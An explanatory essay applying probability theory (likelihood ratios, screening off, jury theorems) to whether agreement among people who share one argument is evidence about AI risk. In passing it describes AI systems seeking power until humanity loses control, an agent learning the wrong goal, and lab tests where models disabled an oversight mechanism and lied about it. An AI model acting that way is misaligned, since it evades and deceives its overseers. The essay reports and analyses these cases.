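# Whether agreement among people who share the same arguments is evidence about AI risk

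## The question and the probability needed to answer it

Many researchers and writers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Many of them give much the same argument, and people often cite their agreement as a further reason to worry. Probability theory has fairly exact tools for judging whether that agreement is evidence of the risk and, if so, how strong it is.

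Suppose a reader works through the argument step by step and finds it fairly convincing. The next day she learns that hundreds of researchers accept it too. (80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reports that hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.) Should she be more confident? She may think that so many informed people are unlikely to all be wrong. But she may also think that they have read only what she has read, so she has already seen whatever convinced them.

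### The argument in outline

One main published source is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six steps, all about the period up to 2070. In plain words:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will model accurately what they could do with more power.
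2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that have this fault and still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that nobody intended, and will do great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
5. People will fail to correct the problem, and it will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
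6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The *shared argument* means these premises and the reasoning and evidence behind them, and an *endorser* is anyone who accepts that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

Steps 3 and 4 need the most explaining. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and training can produce goals they did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, this can happen because the target developers set is only a rough stand-in for what they want, or because the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.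 Step 4 rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Just as a driver needs fuel to reach any other city, a system with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, according to 80,000 Hours.

Each of Carlsmith's steps assumes the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six steps' probabilities. Someone who gives every step 70% gets about 12%, and someone who gives every step 60% gets less than 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate was roughly 5% in 2021 and had risen above 10% by May 2022. So someone can endorse the argument and still think catastrophe probably won't happen. Endorsers agree that the risk is serious, which can be true even if the catastrophe never happens, just as bad wiring is a serious risk in a house that never burns down. The reader wants to know how probable it is that the risk is serious.

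The research group AI Impacts divides the argument differently, into four steps: people will build AI agents, will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and will make them highly competent, so AIs will end up controlling the future. The group names Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, all well-known writers on AI risk, among those who have discussed this argument favourably. It also lists nine other arguments, but cautions that the items on its list often do not use independent evidence.

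*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions found, on a wide range of AI topics, 76% relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two people who endorse an argument in the same six steps may therefore be filling the gaps differently, so "the same argument" is always something of an idealisation. Sceptics also know much of the same material. The paper compared Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, with Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, and found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

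### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives a medical example. One patient in five has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result is therefore three times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one. Multiplying the initial odds of disease, 1 to 4, by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 positive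 results, or about 43%, come from sick patients. A positive result from a test that came out positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would give the same probability, because only the ratio matters.

Suppose the reader began with a 20% probability that AI poses a serious risk, and judges that the shared argument would be three times as likely to look this good if it does than if it doesn't. Her probability rises to 43%. Suppose she then treats each researcher's acceptance as another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. One researcher raises her probability to 69%, two raise it to 87%, and ten raise it past 99.99%. She would then be nearly certain about a disputed question after learning only that ten people read a report and found it as persuasive as she did.

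The arithmetic is correct but she had no right to do it. Likelihood ratios multiply in this way only when the pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*: once you fix whether the claim is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, for a claim H and two pieces of evidence A and B,

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H),

where the upright bar means "given", and the same must hold when H is false. Medical tests can break this rule too. If some harmless substance in a patient's blood sets off the test, it will probably set it off again tomorrow, and a second positive result then adds much less than the first. If the second result always copies the first, it adds nothing and the combined ratio is still 3.

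### Reading a causal diagram

Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect helps show which pieces of evidence are independent. Most of the analysis uses three small patterns, and the table follows the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Its answers normally hold, but they can fail when several influences happen to cancel out.

| Pattern | Diagram | Are A and C related if you do not know B? | And if you do know B? |
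|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | Yes | No |
| Common cause | A ← B → C | Yes | No |
| Common effect | A → B ← C | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky illustrates the chain with a garden sprinkler in Read the Sequences' *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on how much weight an expert's word deserves. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. If you know the sprinkler is on, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 90%. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so if you know only that it is night, the probability is 9%. Now suppose you know both. It would be a mistake to average the two figures, or to let the 9% drag the 90% down. The answer is 90%, because night was only ever a clue to whether the sprinkler was running, and you can see that it is:

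P(slippery | night and sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler).

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this *screening off*. A screens off B from C when learning B no longer changes the probability of C once you know A. Here the sprinkler screens off the night from the state of the pavement. Someone indoors who cannot see the sprinkler can still use the clock to estimate whether the pavement is wet.

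The two percentages are not enough to determine the combined answer. Suppose a householder has spread sand on the pavement and, knowing only that, also puts the chance of a slippery surface at 9%. If he then hears the sprinkler start, he should not raise his estimate to 90%, because the sand still makes the pavement less slippery. The percentages are the same as in the night example, but the combined answer is different because sand, unlike night, acts on the pavement directly.

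The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates a common cause with Reichenbach's own example of a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on one occasion in ten, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is tainted and a 10% chance if it is not. Each actor is then ill 17% of the time. Both are ill 7.3% of the time, compared with about 3% if their illnesses were unrelated. A manager who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to about 43%. A manager who already knows that the food was tainted should put that probability at 80%, whether or not the leading man is ill. Similarly, a report that two people have both read can be a common cause of their opinions, making them agree more often than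 two independent judges would.

Screening off requires knowing the middle variable precisely. Falling air pressure causes both a drop in a barometer's mercury and a storm, so a forecaster who knows the exact pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury, but one who knows only that the pressure is "low" can still use the mercury to find out how low. Similarly, a reader who has judged an argument "fairly convincing" may still be able to learn more about its strength from whether other people agree with it.

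A common effect behaves the opposite way, since learning it can make independent causes dependent. If you roll two dice and the first shows a six, you learn nothing about the second. But if you also know that the total is seven, the second must show a one.

Chains and common causes produce the same pattern of dependence, so you can't distinguish them using statistics on who agrees with whom. You need to know how people formed their opinions.

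### Three questions that people confuse

Disputes about expert agreement tend to conflate three questions: whether AI poses a serious risk, whether the shared argument supports that claim, and whether a given person judges arguments well. The answers can differ because a claim can be well supported and still be false. In the medical example, a positive test supports the diagnosis by tripling its odds, yet 24 of the 42 patients who test positive are healthy, even though nobody has misread the test.

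A claim can also be true when an argument for it is poor, so criticism of the shared argument for AI risk does not show that AI is safe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but thinks the shared argument needs the far stronger premise that a wide range of AI systems would probably pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. He concludes that the leading defences of the argument do not establish the stronger premise.

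Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand human instructions too well to make the crude mistakes of older examples. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. Its refusal seems to me weak evidence about what a system does when it is pursuing a task.

 

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Thorstad could fairly reply that this is far from an attempt to take permanent control over humanity. Two careful people could continue this debate at length, and they would still be debating whether the argument supports its conclusion.

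Objections to the experts' forecasting skill don't weaken the six steps, and would stand however good the steps were. AI Impacts includes expert opinion among its ten arguments because the median members of relevant groups often put the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power between 0.4% and 5%. It also gives the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have shown such skill for speculative events more than five years ahead.

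Whether a researcher accepts the argument depends on both the quality of the argument and the researcher's judgement, so in a causal diagram acceptance is a common effect, like the total of the two dice. Someone who knows only that the researcher accepts the argument cannot tell whether good judgement or a good argument explains it. A reader with a firm opinion of the argument can infer something about the researcher's judgement. If she is sure that step 4 is a mistake, she has reason to think less of the judgement of each new endorser who relies on it.

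## How a judged argument makes other people's acceptance of it redundant

Yudkowsky argues that an expert's opinion should keep very little weight once a listener has also heard the expert's reasons, provided the listener can follow them. He uses two pairs of speakers to make this argument in the 2007 essay from Read the Sequences that also contains the sprinkler example.

Barry is a famous geologist. Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks to Arthur without defending it, and Arthur assigns Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. Then David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics, and each gives what he says is the best case he could make to anyone. David's case is detailed and has references, while Ernie's relies on several unsupported assumptions. Arthur again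 assigns probabilities of 90% and 10%.

So far, reputation and reasons seem to affect credibility in the same way. But suppose Barry and Charles now present full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur checks their references and finds them accurate. He also learns that David and Ernie have about the same credentials (perhaps both are physicists, or neither is). If Arthur understands the technical material, he should now find Barry at most slightly more credible than Charles, but he should still find David far more credible than Ernie. This is because Charles's good case made up for his reputation, while Ernie's leaps of faith would be no better if he turned out to be a physicist.

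### The chain behind the result

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

Truth → Quality of the argument → Expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept them. If you know only that an expert believes something, you can reason backwards to the probable existence of a good argument, and from there to the truth. But the argument is the middle of the chain, so once you know how good it is, it screens off the expert:

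P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

In the chain, the expert responds only to the argument, so an expert who accepts 80% of strong arguments accepts 80% of those with true conclusions and 80% of those with false ones. For someone who already knows the argument is strong, the likelihood ratio of the expert's acceptance is therefore 80 to 80, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

A count of cases shows the same thing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are true, and that 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones have a strong argument for them. Suppose also that the expert accepts 80% of strong arguments and 20% of weak ones.

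| Argument | Expert | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Accepts | 144 | 192 | 43% |
| Strong | Rejects | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| Weak | Accepts | 4 | 112 | 3% |
| Weak | Rejects | 16 | 448 | 3% |

A reader who knows only that the expert accepts a claim has to combine the two "accepts" rows, where 148 of 452 claims are true, so her probability rises from 20% to 33%. If she then judges the argument herself, her probability rises to 43% if it is strong and falls to 3% if it is weak. A reader who starts with the argument learns nothing more by asking the expert, because for a given argument strength, the share of true claims is the same whether or not the expert accepts them.

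The backward inference from an expert's belief to the truth also depends on the chain. Suppose someone draws a playing card. Learning that it is a club is evidence that it is black, and learning that it is black is evidence that it is a spade, but a club is certainly not a spade. So evidence that there is evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, shows that the inference does go through under a screening-off condition. The card example breaks that condition because the suit tells you more than the colour does. In Yudkowsky's chain the condition holds, and the effect of the expert's opinion is easy to calculate:

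P(true | accepts) − P(true | rejects) = [P(strong | accepts) − P(strong | rejects)] × [P(true | strong) − P(true | weak)].

With the numbers in the table, this is about 0.59 × 0.39, or 0.23. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so the expert's verdict can't separate true claims from false ones better than the argument does.

Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Hug the Query*, makes the same point with the Wright brothers. If you go by reputation, the physicist Lord Kelvin outranks two bicycle mechanics who say their plane will fly. If you can follow the brothers' calculations, and Kelvin has none of his own, reputation matters much less. If you watch the plane fly, you hardly need the calculations. Readers of the shared argument for AI risk can check its reasoning but can't yet observe the outcome, and the reasoning is much rougher than the Wrights' calculations.

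### What full screening off requires

An expert's opinion becomes completely redundant only if the reader has the whole argument and can judge it, and the expert's belief has no other connection with the truth.

A mathematical proof nearly meets these conditions. Every inference is on the page, and anyone with enough training can check each one against agreed rules. A famous mathematician's hunch that the theorem is true adds nothing to a valid proof of it. Yudkowsky mentions that he found a minor error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, who had some fifty more years' experience of probability theory, and the algebra settled the matter. A proof doesn't fully meet the conditions because someone checking a long one can miss a mistake, so a second checker is still useful.

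The argument for AI risk is further from meeting those conditions. Carlsmith's report sets out its premises at length, so a reader can get much of the case in one place. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another observed that "quality of the argument" in the diagram covers both the argument that persuaded the expert and the one the expert passed on. For example, a researcher may have accepted step 3, about the difficulty of building safe systems, after years of watching training runs go wrong, and then defended it in print with one paragraph and the example of a coin-collecting agent. A reader's judgement of that paragraph screens off the researcher's acceptance only to the extent that the paragraph captures what the researcher learned in those years.

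Yudkowsky himself allows an exception for counterevidence. Good authorities are more likely to know of facts against a claim, and you can't make up for this just by hearing the facts they considered. If a well-read researcher accepts the AI risk argument, that is some reason to think she knows the main objections and can answer them, even if she never mentions them.

How much reassurance this gives depends on whether anyone has worked out the objections yet. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, meaning a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The arguments for one had significant gaps, and their proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower transition. When other writers later published such arguments, a number of people became much more sympathetic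 to a slow take-off. That does not show that the fast take-off view is wrong, and the essay does not claim a consensus against it. But a reader in 2005 who noticed that the proponents agreed would have learned nothing about objections they had not yet faced.

Whether the reader can judge the argument is a bigger problem. Arthur can look up Barry's references, but the reader can't look up whether safe systems are "much harder" to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, or how likely people are to correct a failure in time. Two careful readers can give such steps quite different probabilities without either having made an identifiable mistake. Yudkowsky's other exception applies here. He says that judging the strength of an inference may take intuitions that you can't develop without an expert's thirty years of experience, so he thinks it right to give slightly more weight to a statement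 about probability from Jaynes than to the same statement from himself.

Experience of this kind is more relevant to some steps than to others. People who train AI systems for a living have seen many of them learn the wrong lesson, and their sense of how often this happens is worth something even to a reader who has studied the published examples. Nobody has comparable experience of humanity permanently losing power, or of recovering just in time. On those steps, an engineer and a careful outsider are both extrapolating. (People also misjudge what they are competent to judge. As another commenter noted, some opponents of evolution are sure that they have understood the technical case and seen through it.)

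The condition that the expert's belief has no other route to the truth fails most obviously when the expert has evidence that is not in the argument, such as unpublished test results. Influences that have nothing to do with the truth are harmless here. When someone asked Yudkowsky, in the discussion of *Hug the Query*, where he got his diagram, he offered a fuller one:

Truth → Argument → Expert's belief ← Noise, Bias

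If some endorsers accept the argument because their friends do, or some sceptics reject it because they work for AI companies, this changes how often each group accepts strong and weak arguments, which makes their opinions a poorer guide for people who have not read the argument. But a reader who has judged the argument has no reason to change her mind about its conclusion because of these biases. Yudkowsky warns that studying biases can do harm if it distracts from the question at issue, since people can have biased reasons for thinking that the sun is shining on a sunny day.

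AI risk also breaks the chain in a way that geology does not. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky says that you obviously cannot make a physical theory true by giving its supporters more authority. But step 5 of Carlsmith's argument is about whether people will fail to correct the problem, and that depends partly on how many of them believe there is one. If endorsers persuade governments and companies to take precautions, their agreement lowers the risk they agree about. A reader forecasting the outcome should take this into account, but she would be treating their agreement as a cause of the outcome rather than as evidence for the argument.

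The result remains useful despite these failures, because a small failure gives the expert's opinion only a small effect on the reader's estimate. Suppose that extra knowledge leads the expert to accept 85% of the strong arguments for true claims and 80% of those for false ones. Her acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 85 to 80, and a reader whose estimate was 43% after judging the argument moves to 44%. If the expert knows something decisive that she has not told anyone, the ratio could be far larger.

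### Running the argument in reverse

One commenter liked Yudkowsky's conclusion but found no support for it in the essay. He thought you could rearrange a few words and make an equally plausible case that authority screens off argument.

The objection is right that the probabilities alone do not determine which factor screens off the other. That depends on the causal diagram, which Yudkowsky assumed. In some cases the reversed diagram is correct. If a committee of engineers decides that a bridge is safe and a press officer then writes up some reasons, the causal order is Truth → Engineers' belief → Argument. Someone who knows the engineers' verdict learns nothing more about the bridge from how persuasive the press release is. The same is true when someone reaches a conclusion by trained instinct and invents the explanation afterwards.

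The objection fails against the essay's main cases, though. Another commenter replied that evidence often changes experts' beliefs but is never changed by them. That supports the original order wherever people formed their opinion by considering the argument. In the table, a reader who knows that the expert accepts a claim still has to choose between 43% and 3%, depending on how good the argument is, so the expert's verdict has not screened the argument off.

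Philosophers have debated a more careful version, about a person's own conclusions. Weatherson, in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, considers someone who draws a conclusion from some evidence and notices that she, a rational person, has drawn it. Counting both the evidence and her conclusion looks like double counting. She could avoid this by letting the evidence screen off the conclusion, as Yudkowsky would, or by letting the conclusion screen off the evidence. Weatherson thinks several influential views need the second approach, including the view that you should give equal weight to your own opinion and that of an equally competent person who disagrees.

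Weatherson rejects the idea that a person's conclusion replaces her evidence, because it leads to a regress. She would have to draw a new conclusion from the fact that she drew the first one. That new conclusion would then replace the first, and so on until she had no evidence left. Weatherson gives the example of a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident, so that whenever he feels 75% sure of a result he should be 73% sure. If only his conclusions count, he must correct the 73% as well, and then the corrected figure. The only figures that need no correction are 0, 50% and 100%, yet he may know that the home team is much stronger and will probably, but not certainly, win. A defender could insist that the fan correct himself only once, but Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there rather than at the evidence.

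The regress is a good argument against discarding evidence once you have reached a conclusion from it. It does not prove Yudkowsky's equation, because a person could have both evidence and a conclusion, deny that either one replaces the other, and count them as two separate reasons.

A different doubt came up under *Hug the Query*. Once someone has watched the plane fly, Kelvin's opinion may be useless only because the probability is already close to 100%, rather than because the observation screens it off. The same is true of a checked proof, so such cases cannot show by themselves that screening off is at work. The table is a better test because the expert's opinion is redundant there even though the probability is 43%, which leaves plenty of room for it to change.

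### Authorities whose verdict replaces your own reasons

Some philosophers come close to the reversed view about certain experts. Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities who direct people's actions, and Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a version for belief. She argues that when you treat someone as an authority, their belief replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them, which she calls *pre-emption*. In her view, this is justified if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself.

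The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose a doctor answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a patient gets it right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the patient always follows the doctor, he is right 90% of the time. If he follows his own opinion in half the cases where they disagree, chosen at random, he is right only 75% of the time, because most of those changes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

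Arnon Keren agrees that authorities give people pre-emptive reasons but objects to this way of defending the idea. In Raz's example, you either sell your shares or you don't, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. A person who disagrees with an expert might do better to stay undecided and so avoid a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that your record will still be better if you follow the expert in both believing and suspending judgement. She accepts that someone who minds error more than ignorance could reasonably suspend judgement more often.

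The doctor example also shows where pre-emption goes slightly wrong. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the patient should be about 93% confident in the doctor's answer if the patient had reached the same answer independently, and about 86% confident if not. Pre-emption would make the patient 90% confident either way, which leads to the right choice but a slightly inaccurate level of confidence. That inaccuracy matters to a reader who wants to know how probable it is that AI poses a serious risk. The philosopher Trent Dougherty similarly objects that people who already have relevant reasons have no cause to set them aside.

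Pre-emption is most plausible when the expert is far more reliable than you are, has already considered whatever you know, and relies on evidence that you could not assess. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of global warming, arguing that so many observations bear on it that someone who tries to check them all will do worse than someone who tries to decide which authority to trust. Yudkowsky would not disagree in such cases, because his result applies only to people who can judge the argument.

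*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) offers a useful test of whether AI risk has authorities of this kind. The paper is about when people should trust the output of AI systems, but it builds on the debate about human experts, and its conditions fit them equally well. Lange recommends treating an authority's verdict as one weighty reason among others, and withholding or reconsidering deference when the question lies outside the area in which the authority has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when you have evidence that the authority has plausibly not considered.

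AI researchers have proven skill at building and testing AI systems, but forecasting the probability of a catastrophe is a different task, and their skill at it is unproven. Well-qualified researchers, such as LeCun and Yampolskiy, also disagree about that probability, so a reader who wanted to defer would have to choose between them, and she could hardly do that without looking at their reasons. Repeated error is harder to establish. The early confidence in a fast take-off is one awkward episode, but its proponents may yet turn out to be right. The remaining condition favours deference, because few readers have relevant evidence that specialists have overlooked.

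A defender of pre-emption could reply that this sets the standard too high. Zagzebski's condition is comparative, so the researchers need only be more likely to be right than the reader is, and a reader who is easily swayed by whatever she read last might do better to follow even a mediocre forecaster. That is a fair point about such a reader, but she would need some reason to think the forecaster is better than she is, and long-range forecasts of AI risk have no record of success that could give her one. Lange also describes an objection that has some force here, which is that people who replace their own reasons with those of their community lose the means of noticing that the community has gone wrong.

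Relying on authority is more plausible for parts of the argument. A reader with no technical training can reasonably take a machine-learning researcher's word for what happened in the coin experiment, and even for how often trained systems behave in similar ways, because researchers can check such claims and have often done so. She can use the answers to form her own view of step 3. On step 5, the same researcher can tell her what tools exist for correcting a failure, but has no comparable record of predicting whether governments and companies will use them in time.

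## Why a crowd is no more reliable than the evidence it shares

No forecaster has a proven record on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but many forecasters together might still be reliable if their errors cancel out, as the errors in many rough measurements of a table do. The best-known argument for trusting a group in this way is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

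### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability, above 50%, of being right. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so learning that some of them are right does not change the probability that the others are. On these assumptions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to choose the correct answer (if both have an odd number of voters, which rules out ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 100% as the group grows.

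If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time in a group of three and about 92% of the time in a group of eleven. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority would be wrong in roughly one of every eight billion votes.

The theorem follows from the law of large numbers. If independent voters are each right 51% of the time, then in a large enough group the share who are right will almost certainly be close enough to 51% to be a majority.

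If the theorem applied to AI risk, the majority view among 301 researchers who were each right 60% of the time would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The mathematics is sound, but real crowds are not infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact, so Dietrich and Spiekermann think at least one of the theorem's assumptions must usually be false. They think the false assumption is independence.

### How people who never communicate can be wrong together

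People's judgments can fail to be independent even if they do not influence each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks a large number of economists, at the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents any contact between them. The economists all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. They may also interpret the figures with the same mistaken theory. Even the weather could affect their forecasts, if it gives them all a headache that day.

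In each case the economists' opinions have a common cause, like the tainted food that made both actors ill. Some common causes, such as the banks' figures, carry information about the question, but others carry none. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the sun is shining. Someone who hears one juror say "innocent" then has reason to think the day is sunny, and so to expect the next juror to say the same.

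The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that these correlations are usually positive, which makes them harmful. If one person is mistaken, it is more likely that the evidence is misleading or the shared theory is wrong, and so that others have made the same mistake. Once you know the common causes, one economist's forecast gives you no further information about another's.

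### Dietrich and List's model

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out what happens when the common cause is a body of evidence. They compare two juries. In the first, each juror views the crime scene from a different angle and finds a separate clue, so a larger jury has more evidence. In the second, all the jurors hear the same evidence in court, so adding jurors adds opinions but no evidence. Condorcet's theorem might hold for the first jury, but Dietrich and List argue that real juries and many expert panels are like the second.

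Their model is a chain:

State of the world → Body of evidence → Votes

The state of the world is whether the defendant is guilty. The body of evidence is everything the jurors are exposed to, including the testimony, the defendant's manner and their own discussions. The jurors' votes depend on that evidence. This is Yudkowsky's chain from truth to argument to belief, except that it ends in many people's beliefs instead of one person's.

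The *ideal reading* of a body of evidence is the verdict a perfect judge would draw from it. The perfect judge does not know what really happened, so the ideal reading can be false. If the wind blows an innocent woman's hair to a crime scene and she has no alibi, the ideal reading may be that she is guilty. Such evidence is *misleading*, even if everyone reads it perfectly.

The model makes three assumptions:

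1. **Common signal.** Once you fix the evidence, the true state makes no further difference to how the jurors vote. None of them has another source of information about the crime.
2. **Independence given the evidence.** Once you fix the evidence, one juror's vote tells you nothing about another's. Jurors disagree only because they interpret the same things differently. One might take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, and another as a sign of guilt.
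3. **Competence given the evidence.** Each juror's *judging skill*, the probability that her vote matches the ideal reading, is above 50%. It can vary with the evidence, and might be 95% when the evidence is overwhelming and 55% when it is confusing.

If you know that a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors vote to acquit, Condorcet's assumptions imply that you have learned nothing about how the eleventh will vote. In Dietrich and List's model, the ten votes are a sign that the jurors' shared evidence is probably misleading, so you should expect the eleventh to acquit as well.

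To see how the proof works, start by holding the evidence fixed. The jurors are then independent, and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading. By the law of large numbers, the majority of a very large jury will almost certainly match it too. This is Condorcet's own reasoning with the ideal reading in place of the truth. Now let the evidence vary. A majority that matches the ideal reading is right if that reading is true, and wrong if the evidence is misleading. So as the jury grows,

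P(majority correct | state) → P(evidence not misleading | state).

The quantity on the right is the *reliability ceiling*. Extra jurors help correct each other's mistakes in reading the evidence, but adding them doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. If the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, a million jurors will be right about 80% of the time.

Earlier models of dependence mostly covered jurors who copy an opinion leader. Copying is less damaging than sharing misleading evidence in one respect: if it is infrequent enough, the voters who think for themselves can outvote the leader when he is wrong. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports that the majority still becomes infallible as the group grows if each voter follows the leader with a probability below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter is right when she thinks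 for herself. For voters who are right 70% of the time on their own, the limit is about 29%. But misleading evidence that everyone shares affects every voter, so there is no unaffected group to outvote the rest.

Dietrich and List's theorem still holds if the arrow from the state to the evidence is reversed, or if the two have a common cause, as long as the evidence is the only link between the state and the votes. In one case they discuss, the defendant bought a gun two days before the crime. The crime did not cause the purchase, but the purchase is still evidence of guilt. This matters for AI risk because a future catastrophe cannot cause anything that people read today. However, facts about how training works could affect both the results of current experiments and the danger of future systems.

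The argument for AI risk may not have a single ideal reading. Dietrich and List suggest that a perfect judge could start from an objective prior probability or from one that the whole group shares. AI researchers have no agreed prior, so two of them might reach different verdicts from the same report without either having misread it. The model treats all such disagreement as error.

### Turning the ceiling into an update

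The theorem describes how often a crowd is right. A reader who hears that people accept a claim wants to know how far to raise its probability, and Dietrich and List also derive a formula for that. In its simplest version, the evidence points the right way with the same probability q whether the claim is true or false, and every judge has the same judging skill s. If n judges all accept the claim, the likelihood ratio is

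[q·sⁿ + (1 − q)·(1 − s)ⁿ] / [(1 − q)·sⁿ + q·(1 − s)ⁿ].

Suppose q is 0.8 and s is 0.7. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for the argument about AI risk. If the claim is true, a judge can accept it by correctly reading good evidence (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), so the probability that she accepts it is 0.62. If the claim is false, she can accept it by correctly reading misleading evidence (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14) or by misreading good evidence (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24), so the probability is 0.38. Her acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.63.

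The table shows the effect of agreement among several judges on someone who began at 10%. The last two columns give the results of wrongly treating the judges as independent and multiplying 1.63 by itself.

| Judges who all accept | Likelihood ratio | Probability | Ratio if independent | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 15% | 1.63 | 15% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 26% | 4.3 | 33% |
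| 10 | 4.0 | 31% | 134 | 94% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 31% | over 10²¹ | almost 100% |

With ten judges, the mistake turns a claim that is probably false into one that is very probably true. The correct ratio can never exceed q/(1 − q), which is 4 here. A huge unanimous group shows almost for certain which way the evidence points, and that is all it can show. (These figures are for an outsider who has heard the verdicts without judging the evidence herself.)

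To see why a crowd with a ceiling of 80% leaves the probability at only 31%, suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are true. The evidence points towards 80 of the true claims and 180 of the 900 false ones. A perfect reader of the evidence would accept all 260, but only 80 of them, or 31%, are true. She would still judge 80% of the 1,000 claims correctly, mostly by rejecting false ones.

In this example, accepting a claim can only mean judging that the evidence favours it. A perfect judge who began by giving the claim a 10% chance of being true would still think it probably false after reading the evidence. Surveys and open letters often leave unclear whether a respondent or signatory thinks that the case for a serious risk has some force or that the risk is probably real, and the difference matters a good deal.

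Dietrich and List consider a criminal court that convicts only if the probability of guilt is above 95%. They conclude that if the ideal reading of the evidence can't raise the probability that high, no jury can either, even if it has ten million members who all vote guilty. With a limiting ratio of 4, a unanimous guilty vote could justify a conviction only if the court had put the probability of guilt above about 83% before hearing from the jury.

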